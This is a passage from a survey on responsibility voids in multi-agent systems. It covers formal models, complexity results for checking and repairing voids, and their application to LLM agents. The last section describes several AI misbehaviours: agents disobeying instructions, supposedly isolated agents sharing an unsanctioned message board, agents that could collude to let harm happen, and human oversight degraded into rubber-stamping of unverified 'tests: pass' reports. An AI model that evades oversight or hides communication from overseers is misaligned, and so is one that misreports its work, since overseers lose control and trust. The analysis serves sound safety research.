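They call an organisation *sound* if every power link meets two conditions. First, whenever *r* has power over *s*, a chain of coordination links must lead from *r* to *s*, so that *s* can learn of its obligations. Second, some role, possibly *r* itself, must control *s*. A program can check both conditions by searching the chart. In the conference example, the program would find a chair who can assign papers but has no way to notify the reviewers, or reviewers whom nobody monitors.

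Royakkers, Grossi and Dignum, in *Organizational Structure and Responsibility*, add a plan that allocates tasks to roles. An agent is responsible for a task if the plan gives the task to a role that the agent fills. Both failures at the conference are then missing assignments. The unassigned paper is a task that the plan gives to no role, and the sick chair leaves a role without an agent. An agent that delegates its task remains responsible for it, so delegation cannot create this kind of void.

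Neither check tests whether anyone can prevent the harm. Suppose a regulator can give both factories orders, inform them and monitor them, but tests the water only after the pollutant has reached the river. The organisation is sound, but the regulator becomes obliged to save the fish only when it discovers the dumping, and by then it is too late. Grossi and colleagues assume that all agents have the capabilities their roles require, which is not true of this regulator.

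Controllers can fail too. Grossi and colleagues regard controlling the controllers as an unsolvable problem, although further levels of control can make success more likely. This is consistent with Jiang and Naumov's theorem, which guarantees that somebody is responsible but not that anybody does the job. Grossi and colleagues also expect monitoring to improve with the number of controllers, which may be too optimistic given the bystander effect.

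### Who must account to whom

An investigator also needs to find out what happened. *Accountability in multi-agent organizations* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2022) describes accountability agreements, in which a designer can specify who must account for which task, who may ask for the account, and under what condition.

In an example from Baldoni and colleagues, Mike kneads the dough, Bart heats the oven and bakes the bread, and Sheila sells it. Harold, the owner, must account for the whole process to any customer who has placed an order. He does none of this work, so he can give a reliable account only if his employees report to him. The designer can check that every elementary task has a responsible agent, and that a chain of agreements carries reports about each part of the process from that agent to Harold and then to the customer. Baldoni and colleagues prove that such a chain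 exists for every part if the agreements follow their construction rules.

A bakery that passes these checks can still have a void under the counterfactual test. If Mike doesn't knead the dough, the customer gets no bread, but Mike could not have guaranteed the bread, because Bart might not have baked it. Nobody is counterfactually responsible for the result, even though everyone can find out what Mike failed to do. The bakery can close the void by making each assigned task an obligation. Mike is then legally responsible. The assignment works as a useful law if the customer always gets bread when everyone does their job.

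Obligations are less helpful when something outside an agent's control goes wrong. If the oven breaks, Bart may have done his best, and Baldoni and colleagues argue that punishing him would achieve little. They make an agent responsible for recovery, and prove that the account of what went wrong can reach that agent through the chain. If Harold can always buy bread from another bakery in time, he is in effect a veto supervisor, with his employees' reports as his sensor. His guarantee then depends on Bart reporting the fault truthfully and in time. The recovery may also fail and need its own recovery, and Baldoni and colleagues let the designer decide where to stop.

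## How hard is it to find the smallest repair?

A designer can often close the same void in several ways, and will usually want the repair that changes least. "Changes least" can mean at least four things. A repair is *minimal* if dropping any part of it brings the void back, and *minimum* if no other repair makes fewer changes. A designer can also give each change a weight and look for the repair with the lowest total weight, or look for the repair that leaves the agents able to do the most.

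These measures can disagree even on the river. Suppose each factory has 20 kg, A chooses first and B sees the choice, but A now has two outlets and can empty its tank through either. A has three options and B has two, so there are six outcomes. The fish survive in only one of them, and the void consists of the four in which A dumps. Three repairs close it (the costs are invented):

| Repair | Who can then save the fish | Changes | Cost | Outcomes removed |
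|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block both of A's outlets | B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Stop B from dumping after A has held back | A | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Let A make B's decision after A has held back | A | 1 | 8 | 0 |

All three repairs are minimal. For example, if A keeps one outlet, it can still use that outlet to kill the fish, and the void returns. The first repair is the cheapest, the other two make the fewest changes, and only the third keeps every outcome possible. But the third also takes a decision away from B, so it is a poor choice if the designer cares about what B can do. The number of changes is a rough guide here, because there is no reason to count one transferred decision as equal to one blocked outlet.

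For void-free laws and for sensors, a designer can reach a minimal repair by dropping unnecessary changes one at a time. Here, the same method could leave two outlets blocked and miss the single change that would also work.

### The check that every search repeats

A program that searches for a repair proposes a change, applies it and checks whether a void remains. It may have to do this many times, so it matters how much computation each check takes.

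If the input lists the whole game tree, the check is fast. Shi writes the void as a logical formula and proves that finding all the outcomes where such a formula is true takes time at most proportional to the formula's length times the number of points in the tree. The void formula has one part per agent, and each part takes one round of backward induction. For a second-order void, a program can repeat the procedure on the outcomes it has just found, so each further order adds one round per agent.

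With many agents, though, the tree is too large to write down, while a formula such as "somebody dumps" stays short. Jiang and Naumov therefore study designs in symbolic form. The agents act once each, in a fixed order, by setting their own true-or-false variables, and a formula over all the variables describes which outcomes are harmless. A factory needs only one variable. Ann needs two to choose a red, white or blue costume. Two variables have four combinations, so two of the combinations must stand for the same colour.

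### Counting "for all" and "there exists"

The difficulty of checking a symbolic design depends on how often "for all" and "there exists" alternate in the question. In an NP problem, the question is whether there exists a choice that passes a quick test. In a Π₂ problem, it is whether for every *x* there exists a *y* that passes the test, and a Π₃ problem adds another "for all" at the end. The Σ classes are similar but start with "there exists". Neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind count as one. A problem is *complete* for a class if it is among the hardest in that class, and most computer scientists believe that complete problems get harder with each further alternation.

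For the original two factories, with A first, the design has no void exactly when the following formula is true:

∀a ∀b [(a ∨ b) → (∃x ∀y ¬(x ∨ y) ∨ ∃y ¬(a ∨ y))]

Each quantifier has a job:

- **∀a ∀b** goes through every profile that might occur.
- **∃x** looks for something else that A could have done.
- **∀y** makes sure that A's alternative works whatever B does next.
- **∃y** looks for something else that B could have done, given A's actual choice *a*. Nobody acts after B, so this part needs no "for all".

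If A dumps, both parts after the arrow are false, so the formula is false and the design has a void.

With more agents, the pattern is still "for all, there exists, for all", so the problem is in Π₃. Jiang and Naumov prove that it is Π₃-complete. To show hardness, they turn any statement of the form "for all *x* there exists *y* such that for all *z*, φ is true" into a design with three agents, who choose *x*, *y* and *z* in that order. The second agent also has a switch, and the outcome is harmless only if φ is true and the switch is on.

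If the original statement is true, the second agent can always prevent the harm, so it is responsible for every harm. If the statement is false, the first agent can choose an *x* for which no *y* is safe. If it does so and the second agent leaves the switch off, nobody is responsible, because the second agent had no safe choice and the other two don't control the switch. The design is therefore void-free exactly when the statement is true. Three agents are enough to make the check hard if each can have many options.

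Checking for diffusion is easier, because for each harm we need to rule out a second agent who could have prevented it, rather than find a first. An agent could not have prevented a harm if, for everything it could have done, there is a continuation that ends in harm. This "for all" merges with the "for all" over profiles, which leaves "for all, there exists". Jiang and Naumov prove that the problem is Π₂-complete.

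Checking for voids and diffusion together is only Π₂-complete, which makes it easier than checking for voids alone. In a design with neither, the first agent on a path who can guarantee that no harm will occur is responsible for any harm further along that path. No later agent can also be responsible, since that would be diffusion. Jiang and Naumov show that this requires the later choices to make no difference to whether the harm occurs. The last "for all" in the void check is then unnecessary, because an action that is safe against one continuation is safe against all of them.

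Therefore, on every path through a design without voids or diffusion, one agent's move settles whether the harm occurs. This is true of the salsa team if Ann dresses last, and of the river with 20 kg at A and 10 kg at B.

Each higher order of responsibility adds another "there exists" and "for all" to the formula. This is because second-order responsibility applies the same test to the void instead of the harm, and the formula for the void already contains one of each. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov prove that checking whether responsibility up to order *d* closes the void is Π(2d+1)-complete, which gives Π₅ for the second order and Π₇ for the third.

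The hardness proof uses 2*d* + 1 agents. The check is much easier for a design with at most *d* agents, because a void of order *d* is then empty whenever the harm is avoidable. The program only has to check whether any outcome is harmless, which is NP-complete.

Jiang and Naumov conclude from the results on voids and diffusion that designers can't find good mechanisms by brute force. That is fair for large symbolic designs in the worst case, but many designs are small. A program can check all 1,024 profiles for ten factories.

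### The cheapest blocks in a tree

If the input is explicit and every change comes from a given list, finding the smallest repair is at most an NP problem, since a program can guess a repair and check it in polynomial time. Some cases are easier, such as redistributing control, for which Mohsen and Naumov give a polynomial-time algorithm.

Blocking branches of a tree is also easy when every agent sees all the earlier moves. The following procedure is new. For each point in the tree and each agent, it computes a price, which is the lowest cost of blocks that would let the agent guarantee, from that point on, that no harm occurs:

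1. At a harmless ending the price is 0, and at a harmful one it is infinite.
2. Where the agent itself moves, its price is the lowest of its prices at the points it can move to.
3. Where another agent moves, we go through the branches. For each one, we pay either to block it or to secure the guarantee at its end, whichever is cheaper. At least one branch has to stay open.

A second number gives the lowest cost of leaving no void beyond a point. It is again 0 at harmless endings and infinite at harmful ones. At any other point, we can leave no void in two ways. We can give one agent a guarantee there, which makes that agent responsible for every harm that follows. Or we can take each branch separately and either block it or remove the void beyond it, again keeping at least one branch open. The number is the lower of the two costs, and its value at the root is the cost of the smallest repair.

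In the river with two outlets, stopping B from dumping after A has held back gives A a guarantee at the root and costs 5. Blocking both outlets gives B a guarantee there and costs 2, so the procedure blocks the outlets. If every block cost 1, A's guarantee would cost 1 and B's would still cost 2, so the procedure would instead stop B from dumping after A has held back.

The running time grows with the number of agents times the size of the tree. The procedure is this fast because it can block each branch separately. But when agents choose simultaneously, a ban on dumping by A applies whatever B does, so one ban affects many profiles. Shi and Naumov found that minimum laws are NP-hard to compute in this setting. The same difficulty can arise in a graph where paths merge, because one blocked move may help on several paths and the procedure would count it more than once.

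### An upper bound for symbolic designs

For symbolic designs, the question is whether some repair of at most a given size leaves no void. Guessing the repair before running the check adds a "there exists" in front of the check's "for all, there exists, for all", so the problem is in Σ₄. If there are at most 20 possible changes, a designer can find the size of the smallest repair by asking this question for at most five sizes, halving the range each time.

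The bound depends on two conditions. First, the repair must have a short description. A list of banned values meets this condition, and so does a new order for the agents. Ten agents can act in more than 3.6 million orders, but each order can be written as ten numbers. A norm with exponentially many internal states fails the condition because it is too long to guess.

Second, each agent must still act only once after the repair. If A takes over a factory that acts after B, A acts both before and after B. A's guarantee then has the form "there exists, for all, there exists", and the complexity of the check may rise above Π₃. The bound therefore covers bans, reordering and a supervisor that acts once, but not every transfer of control.

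The same argument gives upper bounds for other targets. Finding a repair that avoids both voids and diffusion is in Σ₃, because checking a proposed repair is in Π₂. For voids of order *d*, the problem is in Σ(2d+2).

Jiang and Naumov leave the design of mechanisms to future work. Neither they nor Shi states a matching lower bound for repair, but one follows from the hardness proof with three agents by another new argument. The argument starts with any statement that begins "there exists *w* such that for all *x*" and continues as before. It adds a fourth agent who acts first and chooses *w*. The designer may fix any of this agent's variables but may not change anything else.

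Every repair leaves at least one value of *w* possible, and the repaired design is void-free exactly when the rest of the statement is true for every remaining value. So a repair exists exactly when some *w* makes the rest of the statement true, since the designer can then restrict *w* to that value. Minimum repair is therefore Σ₄-complete when the designer may change only certain things.

The problem is also Σ₄-complete when the designer may ban anything and the changes have different costs, since all the other bans can be given costs above the budget. This argument fails if the designer may use any ban and all bans cost the same, because forcing the second agent's switch on might be a low-cost repair. The problem is still Π₃-hard in that case, since with a budget of zero it is the same as the check.

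### What model repair offers

Researchers in *model repair* study a more general problem. They start with a model that violates a logical formula and look for a change that makes the formula true. Their algorithms could help with voids, because the absence of a void can be written as a formula of ATL.

*Model and Program Repair via SAT Solving* (Attie and Saklawi, 2018) describes a method that repairs a graph of states by deleting transitions. The method translates the task into a Boolean formula and gives it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make the formula true. One variable for each transition records whether to keep it, and other variables record which parts of the goal are true in which states. Constraints link the two kinds of variables and require every state to keep at least one transition.

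The method can also be adapted to ATL for games in which agents take turns. Suppose the goal is that a group can reach a good state in the next step. When it is a group member's turn, at least one of the remaining transitions must lead to a good state, and when it is anyone else's turn, all of them must.

Attie and Saklawi do not discuss responsibility, but for the river with one outlet per factory, the constraints for "no void" reduce to a short list. The solver must keep the transition in which A holds back and the one in which B then does the same. It must also delete at least one of "A dumps" and "B dumps after A has held back". It may delete both, since that also satisfies the formula.

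The method finds a repair whenever deletions can achieve one, but not necessarily the smallest. It accepts extra Boolean constraints on the transitions, so a designer could add "delete at most *m*" and lower *m* until no solution remains. Other constraints can protect transitions that the designer can't remove, or require several transitions to be deleted together, as a flat ban on dumping by B would. This covers cases that the price procedure for trees can't handle.

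Deleting transitions creates no new behaviour, so anything that was true on every path stays true. But agents may lose abilities, so the designer has to include the ones worth keeping in the goal. Attie and Saklawi prove that the repair problem is NP-complete for CTL and ATL. Their result covers goals in general, so it doesn't show that removing a void is hard, and on trees it isn't hard. In their tests on a Pentium 4 computer, repairing a random graph of 40 states took under four seconds, and repairing one of 80 states took over three minutes. Newer solvers are presumably much faster, but the method still needs an explicit graph.

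According to Attie and Saklawi, earlier work by Jobstmann and colleagues treated program repair as a game but considered only one repair at a time, and it was guaranteed to find a repair only for invariants, which are conditions that must be true in every state. Ruling out voids this way is harder, because whether there is a void depends on who had power earlier on the path, and each repair can change who had it.

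*Abstract Model Repair* (Chatzieleftheriou, Bonakdarpour and colleagues, 2015) handles large graphs by merging states into groups and repairing the smaller model. A transition between two groups is a "must" transition if every state in the first group can reach some state in the second, and a "may" transition if at least one can. If a condition is true along all "may" paths, it is always true in the full model, and if it fails on a "must" path, it fails in the full model too. Otherwise the answer is unknown, and the program splits a group and tries again, though this doesn't always give a definite answer.

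Chatzieleftheriou and colleagues include minimum change in the repair problem itself, using a measure of distance between models. They prove that their algorithm is sound for all CTL goals, so any repair it returns is correct. They also prove that, for a major fragment of CTL, it finds a repair whenever one exists. They tested it on an automatic door opener and a file-system protocol, where it was much faster than repairing the full model.

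Merging states would make the river example much smaller. If ten factories with 20 kg each choose in turn, the tree has 2,047 points, but these merge into 21 states because all that matters is whose turn it is and whether anyone has dumped. However, CTL can't express what a particular agent can guarantee. To repair voids this way, someone would have to extend the method to ATL and make sure that merging states doesn't change what each agent can guarantee.

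### Revising norms from records

All these methods need a model of the system. *The Complexity of Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) instead uses records of what the agents did. Each record, or *trace*, is a sequence of states, and each trace has the label "good" or "bad". The task is to find a norm that the agents' behaviour violates in every bad trace and in no good one. A norm consists of a triggering condition, a forbidden or required state, and a deadline.

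In one example, heavy vehicles sometimes crash at the bottom of a steep street. A heavy vehicle exceeds 15 mph on the steep stretch in all of the bad traces and none of the good ones. A suitable norm forbids heavy vehicles from exceeding 15 mph from when they enter the stretch until they leave it. "Do not crash" would be useless as a norm, because drivers can directly control their speed but not whether they crash.

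People may already accept an existing norm, so Dell'Anna and colleagues also ask whether a revision within a given distance of it would separate the good traces from the bad ones. The distance could be the number of alternatives that the designer adds to or removes from the norm's conditions. Both finding a norm from scratch and revising one are NP-complete. Sometimes no single norm separates the traces but a set of norms does, and such a set never needs more norms than there are bad traces. In other cases, even a set of norms fails. For example, if a good and a bad trace differ only in that the first state lasts one step longer in the bad one, no norm of this kind can separate them.

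The result depends on the quality of the records. Dell'Anna and colleagues acknowledge that they can't generate provably correct revisions, because their method works without knowledge of what causes the bad outcomes. For voids, a further problem is that a trace contains what the agents did but not what they could have done. If both factories dumped, the trace doesn't show whether either could have saved the fish on its own.

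A norm learned from traces can still close a void through legal responsibility if it forbids individual agents' actions. The example of three factories that each dump on one of three days shows that a learned norm may not do this. Suppose the factories choose simultaneously and the records contain all 27 plans, with the three harmful ones labelled "bad". A norm that fits the labels must forbid only the plans in which all three factories dump on the same day. This is the joint ban from the section on norms, which leaves the void open.

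Separate bans on each factory would close the void, but they would also forbid some of the harmless plans and so contradict the labels. Someone using this method to close voids should therefore allow norms that agents break in some good traces, and look for the norm that rules out the fewest good traces.

The table lists the complexity of the main checks and repairs. "Explicit" means that the input lists every state or outcome.

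| Check or repair | Model | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for voids | Explicit tree | Polynomial | Shi |
| Check for voids | Symbolic, agents act in order | Π₃-complete | Jiang and Naumov |
| Check for diffusion, or for voids and diffusion together | Symbolic, agents act in order | Π₂-complete | Jiang and Naumov |
| Check for voids of order *d* | Symbolic, agents act in order | Π(2d+1)-complete | Jiang and Naumov |
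| Fewest bans that leave no void | Explicit, simultaneous choice | NP-hard | Shi and Naumov |
| Cheapest blocked branches that leave no void | Explicit tree, all moves visible | Polynomial | New argument |
| Cheapest bans that leave no void | Symbolic, agents act in order | Σ₄-complete | New argument, based on Jiang and Naumov |
| Redistributing control | Explicit graph | Polynomial | Mohsen and Naumov |
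| Fewest sensors that leave no void | Explicit tree | NP-complete | New argument |
| Bans that achieve a goal in an extension of ATL | Explicit graph | NP-complete | Galimullin and Kuijer |
| Deleting transitions to achieve a CTL or ATL goal | Explicit graph | NP-complete | Attie and Saklawi |
| Revising a norm within a given distance | Labelled traces | NP-complete | Dell'Anna and colleagues |

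## Do these repairs carry over to systems of AI agents?

The game model doesn't distinguish people from programs, so the proofs would still be valid if AI agents ran the two factories. In most current agents, a large language model (LLM) chooses each step, often by calling software tools that send messages, run code or change files. A proven repair helps such a system only if the game model includes everything the agents can do and every way they can affect each other. Someone also has to be accountable for the agent that the game model identifies as responsible.

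### Does the model include every action and channel?

*Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts older multi-agent systems, which follow predefined protocols, with LLM agents, whose behaviour can be unpredictable. The repairs can still work with unpredictable agents, because if B has a safe action, it prevents the harm whatever A does. This guarantee fails only if A can do something that the model of the system leaves out. Suppose the designer welds A's outlet shut, but A's agent can order a tanker to empty the tank into the river. B can then no longer save the fish by holding back, and the responsibility void returns.

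A ban written into an agent's instructions is weaker still, because the agent can ignore it. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) classifies failures in the recorded runs of its own agents and reports that they disobeyed explicit task instructions in 11.8% of cases. Breaking the ban makes the agent legally responsible, but taking away the tool protects the fish better if no other tool has the same effect.

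The list of actions can also go out of date. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a new version of a model can change how the whole system behaves, and calls for retesting every updated agent. If an update only changes A's habits, B's guarantee still holds. If it gives A a new tool, or makes B worse at closing its valve, the designer has to check for voids again. An agent that closes the valve correctly 95% of the time has no guarantee under the strict test, just like an agent with a faulty gauge.

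Agents can also have communication channels that the designer didn't model. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that supposedly isolated agents had shared an unsanctioned message board. Messages alone can't take away an agent's safe action, because that action works even if the other agents coordinate perfectly. But if a message contains a password, one agent may gain control of another's decisions, and the designer's analysis then no longer describes the actual system.

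Hidden messages also weaken the case for k-oversight, because agents that could each have stopped a harm may agree to let it happen. They may fail together even without communicating. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for how agents hand tasks to each other, warns that relying on a few underlying models creates a single point of failure. Two supervisors that run on the same model may therefore provide much less protection than two independent ones.

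### Who answers for an artificial agent?

Jiang and Naumov tentatively suggest that when a void-free design identifies software as the responsible agent, its owner and manufacturer take over the responsibility. Tomašev and colleagues apply a similar idea to chains of contracts. If A hires B, B hires C, and C's mistake costs A money, A holds B liable even though C made the mistake, and B seeks compensation from C.

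Philosophers disagree about whether people can take on responsibility in this way. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) reviews the debate. Matthias argues that no human is responsible for what a learning machine does, because nobody can predict it. Goetze replies that people can be vicariously responsible for systems with which they are morally entangled. Danaher finds a separate retribution gap in criminal law, and Königs doubts that such gaps are a real problem.

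Matthias's objection is stronger against moral blame than against compensation. The law can make owners pay for damage without finding them at fault, since they chose to use the agent and profit from it. The danger is that a company appoints someone with no real control just to take the blame. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "moral crumple zone", a term from Elish.

Passing on responsibility also requires an agent that is responsible. Suppose one company runs an AI agent at each of the two factories, each factory has 20 kg of pollutant, and the agents choose simultaneously whether to release it. Neither agent is responsible for the dead fish, so the company inherits no responsibility, even though it could have told both agents not to release the pollutant. The designer should therefore include the company in the model as a decision-maker, which has the same effect as merging the factories.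 This doesn't help if the factories have different owners who cannot control each other's agents.

The transfer can also change how many parties are responsible. If two responsible agents have the same owner, only one party is responsible for the harm. But if both the owner and the manufacturer of an agent may have to pay, each can blame the other, so the transfer itself diffuses responsibility.

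Separate owners also make it harder to say what counts as a failure. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that act for different people or organisations and have private information. In some of these failures, an act serves one party faithfully but fails another. If B's agent dumps because its owner told it to, the agent has worked as intended, and a rule that makes owners pay only for malfunctions would not cover the harm.

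### Can a human supervisor keep up?

Adding a supervisor is a natural repair for AI systems, and many companies already require a person to approve what an agent produces. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that this approval becomes meaningless when agents produce decisions faster than people can check them. They say a vacuum exists when somebody makes an irreversible decision and nobody has both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it in the time available.

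If a reviewer needs 12 minutes to understand a software change, they can properly check 40 in an eight-hour day. If agents submit 200 a day, the reviewer has 2.4 minutes for each. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that when the rate of submissions exceeds some multiple of the rate at which the reviewer can properly check them, the reviewer stops judging the changes and approves whatever has passed the automated tests.

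People investigating a failure then trace it from one check to the next without finding anyone responsible. The reviewer relied on the tests, the tests relied on the agent's report that it had finished, and the program coordinating the agents checked only that the agent had made this report. In one of their schematic examples, a program accepts any output that contains the text "tests: pass", even if no one ran the tests.

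The argument depends on five conditions:

- Agents can produce decisions faster than any fixed number of people can check them.
- Each decision needs a recorded human approval.
- Nobody is responsible for batches of decisions.
- The organisation values speed over careful checking.
- Authority applies to each decision separately.

Under these conditions, better training or tools only postpone the problem. Romanchuk and Bondar think more automated tests can even make it worse, because reviewers see more passed tests but have no more time, so they look at less of the code itself.

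An overloaded reviewer can prevent every harm by rejecting every change, like the supervisor with a veto at the end of the pipe. A void, where no one is responsible for a harm, appears only if rejecting a good change also counts as a harm. The reviewer is then like the supervisor who can't see into the pipe. The reviewer has time to check any particular change, but can't know which ones most need checking.

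Romanchuk and Bondar do not test their argument or estimate the critical ratio. They also give no evidence for their claim that careful checking collapses suddenly instead of declining gradually. A reviewer with 200 changes could check 40 properly and leave the other 160 waiting. The organisation's preference for speed prevents this, so the conclusion depends heavily on the fourth condition. Their pessimism about automated tests is also too general. A test that reliably blocks one kind of harm, or removes safe changes from the queue, helps the reviewer.

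Romanchuk and Bondar offer organisations three responses. The first is to limit the agents' output to what people can check, which would cut the number of changes in the example by four-fifths. The second is to make someone responsible for a whole batch or system. This closes a void only if that person can stop the batch and can tell when to do so; otherwise, it only determines who pays for any harm. The third is to let the system act on its own and treat the results as the organisation's liability. They admit that this formalises the vacuum for individual decisions without removing it.

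*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how to put the first response into practice while losing less output. Automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, and people review the rest, up to a fixed limit per reviewer. Above that limit, the system must slow down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. If only 30 of the 200 changes need human review, one reviewer is enough. The organisation also plants known errors among the requests and counts how many the reviewers catch, which gives some evidence of whether the limit is right. Reviewers also need the authority to stop an agent or undo its actions.

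The placement of reviewers also matters. Accidents can arise from interactions between parts that each work as designed, so checking each part can't replace checking the whole system, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues. For example, each factory could have its own reviewer, who knows that 15 kg is lethal but sees only that factory's load. If both reviewers approve 10 kg as harmless, the fish die. A reviewer at the shared pipe would see the combined load of 20 kg.

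### Is accountability impossible above some level of autonomy?

Tibebu and Shemtaga make a much stronger claim. They state a theorem that once AI agents in a feedback loop with people are autonomous enough, there is no acceptable way to assign responsibility, and that no amount of oversight can change this while the agents remain that autonomous.

They divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares, subject to four axioms:

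- Attributability: an agent has a share only if its action affects the outcome.
- Foreseeability: an agent's share is at most the probability it could give the outcome, based on its own action and information.
- Non-vacuity: at least one agent's share reaches a fixed minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The measure of autonomy is a product. One factor is the probability that an AI agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. The other is the fraction of the uncertainty about the agent's beliefs that remains once we know the supervisor's beliefs. Let Λ be the lowest such product among the AI agents in loops that include a human, and let *c* be the number of agents in the smallest such loop. According to the theorem, the four axioms conflict whenever

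Λ > 1 − 1/*c*

The theorem also assumes that each AI agent mixes a human-aligned way of acting with an autonomous one, that every loop settles into a single equilibrium, and that agents can foresee exactly the outcomes they affect.

In the proof, only the agents in the smallest loop can affect the outcome, so by the first axiom only they can have shares. By a lemma, none of them can foresee this outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the second axiom, their shares add up to at most *c*(1 − Λ). With three agents and Λ = 0.7, this limit is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. The shares must add up to 1 to satisfy completeness, so at least a tenth of the responsibility is not assigned to any agent.

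This arithmetic is correct, but the lemma is wrong. Its proof limits how much *information* an agent has about the outcome, then treats this as a limit on the *probability* the agent can assign to that outcome. An agent with no information about the others can still predict something that nearly always happens. Suppose the fish die about 95% of the time and each agent's action makes only a slight difference. All three agents can then foresee the deaths with a probability of about 0.95, so their shares can still add up to 1. An intermediate bound in the appendix includes how likely the outcome was to begin with, but the lemma drops this term.

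The lemma also doesn't account for what an AI agent knows about itself. In a loop of one predictable human and one AI agent, the agent knows its own plans and may foresee the outcome perfectly. The axioms allow AI agents to have shares of the responsibility, so this agent could have all of it.

The threshold also fails in the other direction. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that an acceptable division always exists below it. But if the chance of a harm stays close to 1% whatever the agents do, each of three agents can have a share of only about 0.01. These shares can't add up to 1, even if the agents have no autonomy. The proof avoids this problem only by assuming that the limits on the shares add up to at least 1.

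The paper also does not establish that every loop has an outcome that only its members can affect. It argues that an outsider's action does not change the rules by which the members act. That is true, but the action may still change the inputs to those rules. This happens in the paper's hospital example, where an AI agent that allocates resources is outside the physician's loop but sends its output to an agent inside it.

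The tests don't fill these gaps. Tibebu and Shemtaga used their formula to compute the unassigned share for 3,000 randomly generated systems and confirmed that it becomes positive at the threshold. They acknowledge that this checks only the model's internal consistency. The impossibility result doesn't apply to any of their three worked examples. The hospital has a Λ of 0.175 and a group of trading agents has 0.621, both below the threshold of 0.667, and the AI systems that advise elected officials have no loop with them. The trading system crosses the threshold only when Tibebu and Shemtaga raise its autonomy to 0.70.

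Even a correct version of the theorem would not rule out the repairs, because the counterfactual test doesn't divide responsibility into shares that must add up to 1. Two factories that release 10 kg each are both responsible for the dead fish. The claim that oversight can't help applies to audits and boards that assign responsibility without affecting the outcome, but not to a supervisor with a working valve, who does affect it.

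### What do experiments with AI agents measure?

Experiments with LLM agents measure whether the agents complete tasks, or whether a program can identify the agent that caused a failure. They don't test for responsibility voids, but they give some idea of what downsides the repairs might have and how they might fail.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) analysed seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks with six expert annotators. Its taxonomy, MAST, has 14 types of failure, and the annotators agreed closely on how to apply it (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports one breakdown in which about 42% of failures came from how people specified and designed the system, about 37% from poor coordination between agents, and the rest from how the system checked and ended tasks.

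Cemri and colleagues also tried clearer roles and different ways of organising the agents. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review, reports that these changes were not enough on their own. The team also found that systems with several agents often did little better than a single agent, so a designer who merges control to close a void may reduce performance only slightly. The comparison dates from 2025, though, and newer models may work together better.

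Letting agents see more carries a risk that the game model leaves out. In the model, extra observation never removes an agent's guarantee. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 3,211 failed runs on tasks from medicine to coding and found that many failures emerged only after the agents first saw each other's answers. Groups could agree too early or suppress a correct minority answer. Because the study covered only failed runs, it can't show how often seeing other answers helps. Still, an agent that gains a safe action by seeing more may also become less likely to take it.

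Changing who talks to whom can replace one kind of failure with another. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases in which agents jointly estimated a probability:

| How the agents worked together | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| They criticised each other's answers | The group abandoned a correct minority view |
| Each passed its work to the next | Later agents didn't check whether earlier evidence had any substance |
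| They sought a consensus | Their estimates settled around a midpoint |

These are single cases, so they don't show how common each failure is. The second is a warning for sequential designs. A later agent that could correct an earlier mistake is counterfactually responsible for letting it through, but only a check would have caught it.

Adding a verifier is the obvious response, and Pitre and colleagues recommend checking evidence and trying to recover from errors before the agents finalise an answer. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, verification failures strongly predicted that the whole task would fail. But agents also approved wrong output in 9.1% of cases. An unreliable verifier can reduce the number of harms but can't guarantee against them.

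Finding the agent at fault is also difficult. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 LLM multi-agent systems and had people mark the responsible agent and the decisive mistake in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. The best of their three automated methods identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing. A regulator who used the best method to fine agents would fine the wrong one in almost half the cases, and fines would have to be larger to deter anyone because of these errors.

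*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes newer methods, including AgenTracer, which trains a model on runs with deliberately inserted faults and on replays in which something has changed. A replay can test whether the harm would have occurred if one agent had acted differently, which is different from testing whether that agent could have guaranteed prevention. In the river example with 20 kg at each factory, if only A dumps, such a replay identifies A, but the counterfactual test identifies nobody.

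According to the same paper, these methods mostly work from records of what the agents did and don't use information about who could communicate with whom. An investigator needs that information to check for a void, because whether B knew how to save the fish can depend on it. The records may also be missing. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) lists six kinds of information that an investigator needs about a decision, including its context and logic. In the paper's analysis, which is not an experiment, a system of fixed rules supplies five of the six in full and a system of AI agents supplies none.

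### How do practical delegation schemes compare?

Tomašev and colleagues propose several safeguards for chains in which agents hire other agents. Some resemble the formal repairs, although the framework doesn't include a test for voids:

| Safeguard | Closest formal repair | When it would close a void |
|---|---|---|
| Give each agent only the permissions its task needs | Blocking actions | When some agent can then prevent the harm |
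| Have each agent sign reports on its subcontractors' work | Letting agents see more | When true reports arrive early enough for someone to act |
| Make an agent stop and ask the user for new authority | A veto supervisor | When the user has the time and knowledge to judge |
| Make an agent accept all liability for its subcontractors | None | Only when the agent could have prevented the harm |

The last two are alternative forms of what they call a "liability firebreak", a point in a long chain where an agent must either take full responsibility for everything further down or stop and return to the user. The formal analysis suggests that stopping is better, because it gives somebody a chance to prevent the harm, whereas accepting liability only ensures that somebody pays. They also warn that users who receive too many requests will start approving them without thinking, which is another instance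 of the capacity problem.

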